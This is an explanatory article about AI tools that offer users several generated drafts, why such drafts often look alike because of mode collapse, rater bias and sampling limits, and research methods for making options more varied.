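# Offering Users Several AI-Generated Options to Choose From

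## What happens when an AI offers several drafts instead of one?

Some AI tools answer a single request with several outputs. For example, an image generator may return four pictures, a writing assistant may offer casual and formal versions of a paragraph, and a coding agent may make the same change to a program in more than one way. The user picks the output closest to what they wanted, then keeps it or asks for changes. The practice is older than today's models. It suits requests that leave many details open, as most short requests do.

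### One round, step by step

The secretary of a hiking club might ask an image tool for "a logo", which the club wants to put on caps and trail signs. She doesn't specify whether the logo should show a mountain or a boot, whether it should include the club's name, how many colours it may have, or whether it should be funny. Each of these is an *attribute*, a feature on which two logos can differ. Her *intent* is what she wants from the task, including whatever she couldn't put into words if asked.

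The tool now generates some logos. These are *candidates*, meaning the system has made them but has not yet selected which to show. It then shows some or all of them together as a *set*, and each logo in the set is an *option*. Say the secretary sees four: a round green badge with a mountain, a boot drawn in a single black line, the club's name in hand lettering, and a cartoon goat with a rucksack. She clicks the boot, which is her *pick*. Showing a set and receiving a pick make up one *round*.

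She may use the boot as it is. She may ask for variations on it, and the second set might then show four boots that differ in line thickness or the angle of the toe. Or she may like none of the four and ask for a new set.

A tool can make many more candidates than it shows. *Scaling Group Inference for Diverse and High-Quality Generation* (Parmar, Patashnik and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for image models that typically starts with 64 candidates and ends with a set of four. A person or program has to choose those four, and the user never finds out what the other 60 would have looked like.

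### How one request yields many candidates

A generative model defines a range of possible outputs for each request, and *sampling* means drawing one of them at random, with likelier outputs drawn more often. A text model does this one word (or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next word, the program draws one, and the process repeats with that word added. A different draw early on can lead to a different paragraph. Many image models instead start from random noise and turn it into a picture over a series of steps, guided by the prompt. The tool can produce another picture from the same prompt by changing the noise.

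In *Toward General Design Principles for Generative AI Applications*, Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2023) treat the variability of generative AI's outputs as a core strength, although it breaks an old rule of interface design that a program should respond to the same input in the same way. Many tools let the user adjust this variability through a setting called temperature, with higher temperatures producing outputs that differ more from one another. Weisz and colleagues mention a study of a music tool in which novices dragged the temperature sliders to the far ends to explore the system's limits.

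The simplest way to produce several options is *independent sampling*, which means running the model four times on "a logo" without using the results of one run in another. This does nothing to make the four logos differ in ways the club would care about. Parmar and colleagues observe that it often gives repetitive images, a problem that gets worse with *mode collapse*, a model's tendency to return a few typical outputs when many good ones exist.

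### Why show more than one?

A set of options might do three quite different things for the secretary, and it can do one of them well and another badly.

Offering several logos might simply raise the odds that the secretary gets one she can use, an effect we can call *covering*. Suppose each logo has a 30 per cent chance of suiting her, independently of the others. A single logo then disappoints her 70 per cent of the time, but four all disappoint her with probability 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, so she finds at least one she can use about 76 per cent of the time. For *n* options, each with chance *p*, the chance that at least one suits her is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This calculation holds only if the failures are unrelated. If the tool draws four nearly identical mountain badges and she dislikes mountain badges, the extra three don't help her.

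People who test code-writing models rely on the same effect. Weisz and colleagues describe a measure called pass@k, in which a model produces *k* translations of a program into another language and succeeds if any of them passes a set of tests. A hiking club has no such tests for logos, so somebody has to look at every option. Weisz and colleagues note that this may be difficult when the options closely resemble each other.

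A set can also serve to find out what the secretary wants, so that the next set comes closer. This is *eliciting*. Her click on the boot suggests that she prefers boots to mountains, or line drawings to filled shapes, or black to green. It doesn't tell the system which of these it was, though a second round could. (A company may also store picks to train later models, but here the pick serves the club's own logo.)

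A set of drafts can easily do well at covering without doing well at eliciting, or the reverse. If the secretary would use none of the four logos but can say that the goat comes nearest, the set has failed at covering but may still have done well at eliciting. Someone who wants a boot logo and is shown four attractive ones will almost certainly find one she can use, but her choice will reveal almost nothing about whether she wants the club's name on it.

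The secretary may also have had no view on whether a hiking club's logo should be funny. She sees the goat, laughs, and from then on wants a funny logo. Seeing the drafts has helped her form an intent she didn't have when she typed the request. Before seeing the goat, she would have accepted a sober badge, whereas someone who already had a taste for cartoon goats but couldn't describe it would have turned the badge down. She would click the goat in either case, so her pick alone doesn't show whether she just formed the preference or already had it.

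Weisz and colleagues make a related distinction between production tasks, where the user wants a single satisfying result, and exploration tasks, where the user wants to see a range of possibilities. They suggest designs that help people filter and compare outputs for production, and designs that help people collect, mark and change outputs for exploration. The same request can be either kind of task. For example, a request for a club logo is production if the printer needs a file by Friday, and exploration if the committee hasn't yet agreed on what sort of club it is.

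### Evolved images, galleries, grids and drafts

The problem first arose in computer graphics, where a program renders a scene or animation from a long list of numbers and it is hard to guess which numbers will produce a picture one likes. One early remedy was *interactive evolution*. The patent *Dispersion heuristic for design gallery interfaces*, which cites Todd and Latham's 1992 book *Evolutionary Art and Computers*, describes how the computer generates and displays some outputs, the user selects a few for further exploration, and the computer bases its next choice of numbers on that selection. This is a fairly pure form of eliciting, because the user picks the better pictures without ever having to say what makes them good.

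Interactive evolution keeps the user waiting if every picture takes minutes to compute. Marks, Andalman and colleagues (1997), in *Design Galleries*, judged it unusable for any process that can't run in close to real time. In the main alternative, inverse design, the user states the goal as a mathematical formula and the computer does the search. That fails because people often can't specify beforehand what would make a picture good, even when they can recognise a good one on sight.

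They proposed doing the slow work in advance. To light a scene, for example, their system tried eight lights at each of about 500 positions, which makes 4,000 candidates, and computed a thumbnail image for each. It discarded those that left the scene nearly dark. Then it repeatedly added the light whose image differed most from its closest match among those already chosen, until it had 584. The user saw a row of eight images. Clicking on one brought up eight related images in a second row, and clicking on one of those brought up eight more (8 + 64 + 512 = 584). Rendering the full-size pictures for one such gallery beforehand took about five hours.

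The user now only had to recognise and select pictures. The computer needed to measure how similar two pictures were, but no longer how good each one was. Marks and colleagues note that similarity can often be measured even when quality can't. Somebody still had to choose the similarity measure, and the gallery could only spread out pictures along the differences included in that measure. In the terms used above, a gallery aims at covering, since it tries to lay out everything a person might want. It also doesn't need any input from the user to decide what to compute next.

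Generative models brought sets of options to a much larger public in the early 2020s. Text-to-image services such as Midjourney returned a grid of pictures for a sentence of text, and chat tools tried something similar with written responses. When Google launched its chatbot Bard in March 2023, its *Try Bard and share your feedback* promised users a few different drafts of a response so that they could "pick the best starting point". SecurityInfoWatch's *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT* reported another reason from Jack Krawczyk, a Google manager. He said that a single answer carries a "sense of authoritativeness", and that three drafts remind people that the system can't produce perfect answers. That aim is sensible, but it differs from the three purposes above, because three drafts could achieve it even if neither of the others suited the user better than the first.

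Bard's drafts soon showed the problem with independent sampling. 9to5Google (2023) found that the other drafts often added little or no information, with recipes and similar topics the most common exception. Search Engine Land's *Google Bard adds more variety to drafts* (2023) reported that Google changed the feature in April 2023, a month after launch, to make drafts, in Google's words, "more distinct from each other".

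### What the products offer in late 2026

Midjourney still presents images in a grid. Every prompt produces four, according to Midjourney's *Getting Started Guide*. The user can then pick one and ask for further versions of it. Midjourney's *Variations* describes two strengths: subtle variations change small details, while strong ones keep the main theme and alter much more. So the club's secretary can pick an image and indicate roughly how much she thinks the boot still needs to change. If none of the four will do, a button generates a new set, at least in the interface shown in ASLA's *Variation and Upscale Functions in Midjourney* (2024). Enlarging a chosen image to full size comes last, and it makes sense to wait because this step can use twice as much computing time as the initial images did, according to Midjourney's *Upscalers*.

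Judging by Google's, chat tools now offer multiple drafts more sparingly. In August 2026, Google's *Use Gemini Apps* still described a "View other drafts" button in Gemini, formerly Bard, but only for some prompts, only on the latest response, and not where Gemini has drawn on other apps. Another Google help page, *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps*, explains that users can also ask for the latest response again and move between versions with arrows. They get each alternative only after deciding that the last one might not be enough. Makers of writing tools sometimes decide in advance how the versions will differ. Shape of AI's *Variations*, part of a catalogue of interface patterns, describes how Grammarly and Writer show, for example, a more professional version of a text and a more casual one. Because the difference is set beforehand, a user's pick clearly shows which side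 of it they prefer.

Coding agents, which edit programs for users, offer options as competing attempts at the same task. In the code editor Cursor, the /best-of-n command gives one instruction to several models at once. Cursor's *Worktrees* explains that each model works in its own isolated copy of the project, and the user's main copy doesn't change until the user picks a winner. According to Cursor's announcement of the command, another agent comments on the results and can merge parts of different attempts if the user asks. For work on visual interfaces, a speaker at AI Engineer Europe 2026 described previewing the competing designs before choosing one, which lets a coder choose by eye, much as someone would choose a logo. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can make one to four attempts at a task in the cloud, and the default is one, according to the May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Command line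 options*. Midjourney's default is four, presumably because people can compare four logos at a glance, while four rewrites of a program take time to run and even longer to read.

Makers also withdraw or move the feature. Cursor used to have a "Use Multiple Models" switch in its local editor. The switch now appears only when a user starts an agent in the cloud, an intentional change according to a reply in the forum thread */best-of-n does not run parallel model worktrees*. The typed command replaced it locally with version 3, in April 2026, and the replies under Cursor's announcement were mostly hostile. Users complained that the new method was slower, consumed more of their paid model usage and sometimes put changes in the wrong copy of the project. One had used Cursor specifically because it could produce several proposals for the same interface, and saw no reason to stay without this.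 These complaints come from people who cared enough to post, so they don't show how many others ever used the switch.

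## Why do several drafts from one model look alike?

Drafts sampled independently can still look alike because they all come from the same probabilities. If the model gives one answer 80 per cent of the time, the chance that four drafts will all contain it is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure how alike a model's drafts are by the chance that two drafts give the same answer, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the answers. With ten equally likely answers, the chance is 10 per cent. If one answer has a probability of 91 per cent and the other nine have 1 per cent each, the chance rises to about 83 per cent, although the model can still produce all ten. So a user who sees the same idea four times can't conclude that the model has no others. In an example of one answer dominating,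 from *Sampling More, Getting Less* by Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked to name a random city in the world.

### Counting the answers that differ

Two long texts almost never match word for word, so a useful test has to detect when they are versions of the same idea. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) count two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Under this definition, called *functional diversity*, two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one answer.

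They assembled 1,100 prompts that have many good answers, writing 100 themselves ("Tell me a riddle") and taking 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. They ran each of 20 models ten times on every prompt, without altering the models' own probabilities. To train a classifier to sort the answers, they labelled 1,100 pairs by hand, using 1,000 for training and the other 100 for testing. The main text says the classifier agreed with the human labels 79 per cent of the time, but an appendix puts its accuracy at 71 per cent. With that much error, small differences between models are less reliable than large ones.

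Their first score, distinct_k, is the number of functionally different answers among *k* samples. The second also considers quality, and assumes a user who reads the answers in order and may lose patience. After each answer, the user goes on to the next with probability *p*, which Zhang, Diddee and colleagues set at 0.8. An answer that repeats an earlier one is worth nothing, and a new one is worth its quality *uᵢ*, on a scale from 1 to 10:

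utility_k = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*ᵏ) × Σ *p*ⁱ⁻¹ × (*uᵢ* if answer *i* is new, otherwise 0)

Suppose the hiking club's secretary asks a chat tool for a motto and gets four drafts, each of quality 8. The first, second and fourth make the same joke about blisters, and only the third has a different idea, so distinct₄ is 2. The utility is 8 × (1 + 0.64) divided by (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512), or about 4.4, compared with 8 for four different mottos that were equally good.

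The table shows some of the results. The number before "B" is a model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility (maximum 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

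All the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Gemini line gave fewer than three distinct answers in ten. Larger models often gave fewer than smaller ones from the same family, though GPT-4o gave slightly more than GPT-4o mini, and the 405B Llama gave more than the 70B one. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most distinct answers but scored poorly on utility because many of them weren't good.

Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 prompts they had written, and as a group they gave more varied answers than most of the models. For "What's the best car to get in 2023?", the five GPT-4o answers printed in the paper all recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid, while the eight people named eight different cars. But this compares one model with eight people, and Zhang, Diddee and colleagues point out that any one person would probably keep naming the same car. Consistency may be welcome in advice about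 cars, but it's of little use to someone who has asked for four options.

### Measurements from 2026

All these models are now old. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) collects scores from several benchmarks but lists no NoveltyBench result for Claude 4 models or Gemini 2.5. Evidence on newer models comes from other tests.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared models from five families released between 2024 and 2026, using 30 answers from each model to each of 279 open-ended prompts. It measured similarity in 25 ways, from shared meaning to the use of headings and lists. The similarity among a model's own answers changed significantly over the period on 22 of these measures, and it increased on 17 of the 22. But different models moved apart on 14 of the 21 measures where the distance between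 models changed.

Qiu and colleagues also asked people to rate how similar pairs of answers were. Meaning affected the ratings most, but writing style had a separate effect. This complicates NoveltyBench's rule, which mostly disregards style. Seeing the same points in a bulleted list might help someone deciding how to lay out a notice, but not someone looking for a new argument.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers. At that rate, if a user chose one of these models at random and drew four metaphors from it, all four would feature a river at least 42 per cent of the time (0.805⁴), since differences between the models can only raise the average. Time was, however, one of the least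 varied of the twelve subjects tested. An answer could contain several comparisons, and a sculptor appeared in 18 per cent of answers and a pickpocket in 16 per cent.

Researchers often measure how similar two texts are by turning each into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and checking how closely the two lists point in the same direction. Jiang and colleagues (2025) used these scores, with 0.8 as one threshold, to argue that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind". Schaeffer and colleagues criticised such strong claims. They found that 20 to 32 per cent of answer pairs expressing different ideas also passed that threshold, because both answered the same prompt. The pairs in Jiang and colleagues' paper passed it two to three times as often, so some real repetition remains after this correction.

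Asking for variety doesn't always fix the problem. In *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among the closed models when the prompt asked for diverse analogies, but its variety was still limited. Switching models doesn't guarantee a new idea either. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared one-word answers from 105 models and found that 27 of them gave only answers that at least one other model also gave.

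### How human ratings can narrow a model

Developers usually build a chat model in two stages. They first train a *base model* to predict text from a vast collection. Then, in *post-training*, they adjust it to follow instructions and give answers that people like. They often do this by having people rate answers, fitting a reward model to predict those ratings, and training the language model to produce answers that get high predicted ratings.

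Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that the ratings themselves cause mode collapse. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and to judge easily read text as truer and better. If raters do this too, they will favour conventional answers over unusual ones of equal merit. Zhang, Yu and colleagues call this *typicality bias*, and use the base model's probability for an answer, π_ref(*y* | *x*), as a stand-in for how typical it is. For a request *x* and an answer *y*, the reward becomes

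*r*(*x*, *y*) = *r*_true(*x*, *y*) + α log π_ref(*y* | *x*) + ε(*x*)

Here *r*_true is how good the answer really is, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is noise.

Training then looks for the model π that maximises the average reward minus β times the *KL divergence* from the base model, a measure of how far π has moved from its starting point. The penalty stops the model from drifting into strange text that happens to fool the reward model. The best π has a simple form:

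π*(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_ref(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β)

To verify this, one can rewrite the whole objective as a constant minus β times the divergence between π and π*. That divergence reaches its minimum, zero, when the two match. Now put the biased reward into the formula. The noise is the same for every answer to one request, so it cancels. The typicality term becomes exp((α/β) log π_ref), which is just π_ref to the power α/β. Together with the π_ref already there, this gives

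π*(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_ref(*y* | *x*)^γ × exp(*r*_true(*x*, *y*)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The last factor is the same for equally good answers, so the trained model's probabilities for them are proportional to the base model's probabilities raised to the power γ. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which makes likely answers even more likely.

For example, the base model might give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two equally good mottos for the hiking club, one about summits and one about boots. With γ = 5, training raises each probability to the fifth power, which gives about 0.88 and 0.12 after rescaling. Four drafts from the base model would all contain the same motto about 16 per cent of the time (0.6⁴ + 0.4⁴). After training, this would happen about 61 per cent of the time, almost always with the summits motto, so users would often not see the boots motto even though it is just as good.

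To test for the bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They paired answers to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings, which gave 6,874 pairs. Within a pair, the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each give or take 0.07.

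This is good evidence that raters favour likelier text, but some of the measured bias may be good judgement, since a clumsy or confusing answer can be both less likely and less helpful than an equally correct one. The estimates also can't go directly into the formula for γ. Zhang, Yu and colleagues fitted them to the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of only 0.0057 on the total. So the test supports a γ above 1, but the 5 in the motto example is an invented value.

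### Losses elsewhere in training

A model can lose variety without any typicality bias. Maximising average reward does not favour variety, since always giving one of two perfect answers scores as well as alternating between them. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss to this objective and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. Even a small error in the reward model can then greatly reduce variety. Suppose the base model gives the two mottos equal probability, but the reward model wrongly scores one 0.1 higher. With β at 0.05, the formula for π* multiplies the odds by e², about 7.4, and the split is again 88 to 12. Nobody could tell from the drafts alone whether the cause was raters' taste for the familiar or a slightly inaccurate reward model.

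Both explanations concern training on rewards or preferences, but Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that a model can lose most of its variety before that training begins. They studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose makers released a copy after every stage of training, and compared 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. One line of models, Think, first learned from about 2.3 million worked answers written by two other AI models, which removed 62 per cent of the base model's variety in meaning. The next stage, training on pairs of better and worse answers, removed only 4 points more. The Instruct line, which learned from a wider range of sources, lost 38 per cent in the first stage and 23 points in the second, finishing at about the same level as Think.

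Human ratings of Think's answers can't have caused a loss of variety that came before its preference training. Ratings might still have contributed indirectly if the two models that wrote the examples had already lost variety during their own training. Karouzos and colleagues connect the loss to the data, and the Instruct line offers some support. It started from the narrowed Think model and regained a median of 40 per cent of the lost variety when trained on broader examples. The researchers caution that retraining a collapsed model may also have had some effect.

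Work by Skobelev and colleagues also suggests that learning from examples doesn't have to make a model's output less varied. They trained four small models on people's answers to three large surveys. At first, three of the four repeated answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the survey data did, but with enough examples all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, some models' solutions started out more varied than human ones and also moved closer to the human level.

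Post-training also reduces variety by removing bad answers. In a test of short Python programs, Karouzos and colleagues found that only 38 per cent of Olmo's loss of variety remained when they compared correct programs alone. The rest came from differences among incorrect programs. In a test of following precise instructions, 83 per cent of the loss remained among correct answers. For stories, the trained models beat the base model in over 97 per cent of comparisons, but their stories were more alike in meaning, even though Think's wording was more varied. A user could easily get four well-written drafts that tell nearly the same story in different words.

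### Why a higher temperature helps only so much

If training has made a model's probabilities too lopsided, an obvious remedy is to flatten them by raising the temperature setting. With temperature *T*, the program raises each possible next word's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, higher values bring them closer together, and lower values push them further apart.

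Typicality bias works like a lowered temperature, since it raises probabilities to a power γ above 1. Setting the temperature *T* to γ would in principle reverse this, but it would also shrink the advantage that training gave to good answers, because temperature applies to the whole formula and turns exp(*r*_true/β) into exp(*r*_true/(βγ)). This calculation also assumes that temperature acts on whole answers. In practice it acts on one word at a time, which makes things worse because so many of the possible next words would be wrong.

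Say a model is completing "The club's logo shows a …". It gives "mountain" a probability of 90 per cent, and "boot", "goat", "tent" and "compass" 2 per cent each. The last 2 per cent is spread evenly over 20,000 words that make no sense there. At a temperature of 1.25, the four good alternatives rise from 8 to about 12 per cent in total. The nonsense words rise from 2 to about 22 per cent, because there are so many of them, though each is still very unlikely. Over ten such words, the chance of avoiding nonsense falls from 82 per cent to about 8 per cent.

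Banayeeanzade and colleagues call this steep peak with a long tail a failure of *shape calibration*. They proved that, under simplified conditions, the failure gets worse as the text gets longer. If nearly every output has to be valid, the share of valid outputs that the model effectively covers roughly halves at each point where the text could validly go more than one way. After ten such points, that share is at most about one in a thousand.

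Many programs therefore discard unlikely words before drawing one. *Top-k sampling*, for example, keeps only the *k* likeliest. This works well if all sensible words rank above senseless ones, but Banayeeanzade and colleagues, using another model to judge the completed texts, found sensible and senseless words mixed together far down the list. They call this a failure of *order calibration*. It means that no cutoff can keep all the sensible words without also keeping senseless ones. When they used the second model's judgments to keep only sensible words for the first two steps of an answer, the drafts scored 0.40 for variety of meaning, compared with 0.33 for the best standard filter and 0.25 for no filter, although scores varied widely from case to case.

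They describe how the probabilities fail when a model writes but leave open which stage of training caused this, so their account is compatible with any of the causes above. It explains why adjusting the sampling settings has limits. Changing the prompt can do more because it changes the probabilities the model draws from. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues recovered much of the missing variety with some prompts, and Verbalized Sampling also relies on changing the prompt.

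### Variety against fidelity in image models

Many image models have a further source of sameness that operates while the picture is being made. At each step from noise to picture, the model predicts which part of the current image is noise and should go. In *classifier-free guidance*, a method that Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced, the model makes this prediction twice, once with the user's prompt and once without it. The program then exaggerates the difference:

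guided prediction = prediction without prompt + *w* × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

With *w* = 1, the result is the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Higher values push the picture further towards the features that distinguish images matching the prompt from images in general. This improves *fidelity*, which is how closely the picture matches the prompt, and often makes the picture look cleaner.

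Guidance reduces variety because it magnifies differences in how well pictures match the prompt. It makes the model produce pictures approximately in proportion to *p*(picture) × *p*(prompt | picture)^*w*, where *p*(prompt | picture) is the chance that a given picture would have that prompt as its caption. Suppose mountain, boot and cat badges are equally common overall, but a mountain badge is three times as likely as a boot badge to have the caption "hiking club logo", and a hundred times as likely as a cat badge. Without extra guidance (*w* = 1), mountains outnumber boots by 3 to 1 and cats by 100 to 1. With *w* = 3, they outnumber boots by 27 to 1 and cats by a million to 1.

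The secretary is glad the cats are gone, but she wanted a boot. If we ignore the cat pictures, the chance that all four of her options show a mountain rises from about 32 per cent to 86 per cent. The four pictures may still differ in colour or peak shape, because each starts from different noise. Lowering *w* would produce more boots, but also more pictures unrelated to hiking.

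## How can a system make the options differ in ways that matter?

To make its options differ, a system can change the request it sends to the model, plan the differences before drafting, use a model whose training rewarded variety, or generate many candidates and choose a varied set from them. Changing the request is the easiest, since anyone with a chat window can do it. Training takes the most work and requires access to the model's parameters.

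### Keeping earlier answers in the conversation

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues used NoveltyBench to compare four ways of asking a model for several answers. They collected eight answers to each of their 100 handwritten prompts from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Resampling, or independent sampling, repeated the same request. Paraphrasing reworded the request for every answer. A system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's request, described the model as "a producer of unique answers". In-context regeneration kept all the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one.

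Paraphrasing and the system prompt increased variety only slightly. In-context regeneration worked best. With it, all three models produced about as much variety as the eight researchers who had answered the same prompts. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro also scored higher than the researchers on utility, which combines novelty and quality.

An instruction to be unique does so little because each run starts without the other runs' answers, so eight runs can all arrive at the same unusual idea. Suppose a model can produce four mottos for the hiking club, with probabilities of 80, 10, 5 and 5 per cent. Four independent drafts then contain only 1.7 different mottos on average. If the earlier mottos are in the conversation and the model obeys the request to avoid them, the four drafts contain all four mottos.

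This method is slower than generating independent drafts, which can run side by side. Each draft has to wait for the one before it, and the conversation gets longer with every answer. Somebody waiting for four rewrites of a program will notice the delay, though the secretary asking for mottos won't.

### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

With Verbalized Sampling, a system prompts the model for the whole set in one reply, say five answers with a probability next to each. The system can request answers from the model's full range, or only those with a probability below 0.10.

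Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that a model whose outputs have collapsed still gives a typical response to any request, but what is typical depends on the request. Asked for a joke about coffee, the model gives the most familiar one, but a request for a range of jokes with their probabilities should produce something closer to the range of jokes in the text it first learned from. The researchers tested this with the names of US states. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for states with their probabilities, the averages over ten trials came close to how often each state appears in RedPajama, a large public collection of training text. When they simply asked for a state, they kept getting states such as California and Texas.

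The main tests of Verbalized Sampling covered poems, stories and jokes. To make the comparison fair, every method produced 30 answers per prompt, so direct prompting needed 30 calls to the model, while Verbalized Sampling needed six calls of five answers each. The variety score was one minus the average similarity of the answers' embeddings, and Verbalized Sampling scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as direct prompting. For a story beginning "Without a goodbye", three direct answers all had a woman called Elara vanish and leave her side of the bed cold. Verbalized Sampling produced stories about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapses in the middle of a song.

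A user who sees five options from one call cares only about the differences among those five. If the score averages over all pairs among the 30 answers, only 60 of the 435 pairs come from the same call, so the score mostly measures differences between answers from separate calls.

People also rated how different pairs of answers were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). This comparison included a request for a list without probabilities.

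| Task | One answer per request | List | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the plain list achieved 93 per cent of the improvement, so the probabilities hardly mattered. The benefit probably came from writing the jokes together, where each can avoid the ones before it, as in in-context regeneration. For stories, the plain list achieved almost none of the improvement, and nearly all of it came from the probabilities. The samples were small, however, with 90 pairs judged per task, or about 30 per method if the pairs were evenly split. Raters also agreed with each other only moderately about poems.

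Verbalized Sampling also seems to recover much of the variety that a model can still produce after post-training but no longer shows when prompted directly. In a test on poems with Tulu 3, an open model family released at several stages of training, the base model scored 45.4 per cent for variety. After preference training, direct prompting scored 10.8 per cent and Verbalized Sampling about 30 per cent.

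On 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, such as "Name a US state", Verbalized Sampling found more of the correct answers than the other methods did, and nearly all the answers it returned were correct. Quality in creative writing is harder to establish, because it was scored by another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By those scores, the basic method made the writing somewhat worse, especially with smaller models. Two longer versions, one asking the model to reason before answering and another asking for further batches in the same conversation, improved the writing of larger models. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. This is encouraging for newer models, but the comparison covers only two pairs, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against their smaller versions.

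With this method, a user can increase variety by asking for less probable answers, and can combine this with a higher temperature. However, quality drops when one call has to produce too many options, and writing five stories in one reply takes much longer than writing one.

### Planning the attributes first

Neither prompt specifies how the options should differ. The secretary could get five mottos that each make a different joke, when she needed to find out whether the motto should be a joke at all.

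*Luminate* (Suh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is a writing tool that chooses the attributes on which its options will differ before it writes any of them. If a user types "write a story about a rabbit", Luminate has a language model list attributes that matter for such a story, with several possible values for each. One attribute might be the setting, which could be a forest, a city, a burrow or an underwater kingdom. For each option, the program picks one value per attribute at random and sends these values to the model as requirements, along with the user's request. Because the differences come from these requirements, the model can generate all the options in parallel.

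Suh and colleagues built the tool this way because they think that working from a single draft can keep people from exploring other possibilities. The model fills in the attributes that a short request leaves open. The user reads about a curious, adventurous rabbit, realises that they would prefer a shy one, and says so. Every later draft is then about a shy rabbit, and the user may never consider the attributes that the first draft didn't lead them to question. Psychologists call this kind of early commitment *fixation*. According to earlier research that Suh and colleagues cite, even experts find it hard to list the attributes unprompted in their own field.

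Luminate shows the options as dots on a canvas. The user can arrange them by one or two attributes, for example with genre on the horizontal axis and setting on the vertical, and zoom in from titles to keywords, summaries and full texts. A "More Like This" button produces more options with the same attribute values. The user can also add a missing attribute, such as the story's time period, and Luminate then revises all the existing options so that each has a value for it.

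Choosing values at random works well here because the sets are large. With 40 options and eight possible settings, every setting has about a 96 per cent chance of appearing along with all the others at least once. In a set of four, the chance that all the settings differ is only 41 per cent. If an attribute has just two values, such as first-person and third-person narration, all four options will have the same value an eighth of the time. A tool that shows small sets would do better to spread the values across the options deliberately. Even the large sets contain only a tiny sample of the possible combinations. Luminate's settings in the study allowed up to five attributes with eight values each and three more with five levels each, or about four million combinations.

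Fourteen professional writers tried Luminate for up to 25 minutes on tasks such as short stories, emails and advertising copy. All 14 found the attributes useful, and one said they had made her consider for the first time how much empathy her text should show. Ten preferred Luminate to ChatGPT for creative writing. One of the others liked ChatGPT for its simplicity and didn't need long or complicated responses. Luminate scored 82 out of 100 on a standard questionnaire about support for creativity, with exploration rated highest.

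These reactions are promising, but the study had no control group. The writers compared a new tool, which a researcher had just spent 25 minutes teaching them, with their memories of ChatGPT. They said they felt less fixated, but Suh and colleagues did not test whether their writing was better or more varied. Eight of them later used the tool for about two weeks, and all eight still preferred it for brainstorming. This makes it less likely that they liked the tool only because it was new, although these eight had either shown interest in it or said they needed more time with it. Several writers also found 40 options overwhelming.

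Luminate needs considerable computation because, after planning the attributes, it makes a call for every option and more calls to write the titles, keywords and summaries. It also doesn't check whether an option labeled "underwater" really takes place underwater. Its language model, text-davinci-003, is long out of date, and a current model would probably follow the requirements more reliably.

### Training a model to vary its answers

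The right training could make even independent drafts differ. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, a method that changes what a model is rewarded for. DARLING builds on a common form of training in which the model writes several answers to one prompt and a reward model scores each. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

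DARLING adds a classifier that decides which answers are functionally the same. The diversity of an answer is the share of the other answers that differ from it, and the new reward is

reward = quality × diversity

Suppose the model writes four mottos for the club. Three make the same joke about blisters and have quality scores of 9, 8 and 8. The fourth, about a lost map, scores 7. Ordinary training would make the map motto less likely because it scores below the average of 8, even though it is the only alternative to the blister joke. Under DARLING, each blister motto has a diversity of 1/3 because it differs from one of the three others, while the map motto differs from all three and has a diversity of 1. Multiplying quality by diversity gives rewards of 3, 2.7, 2.7 and 7, with an average of 3.8. Training now makes the map motto more likely and the blister mottos less likely.

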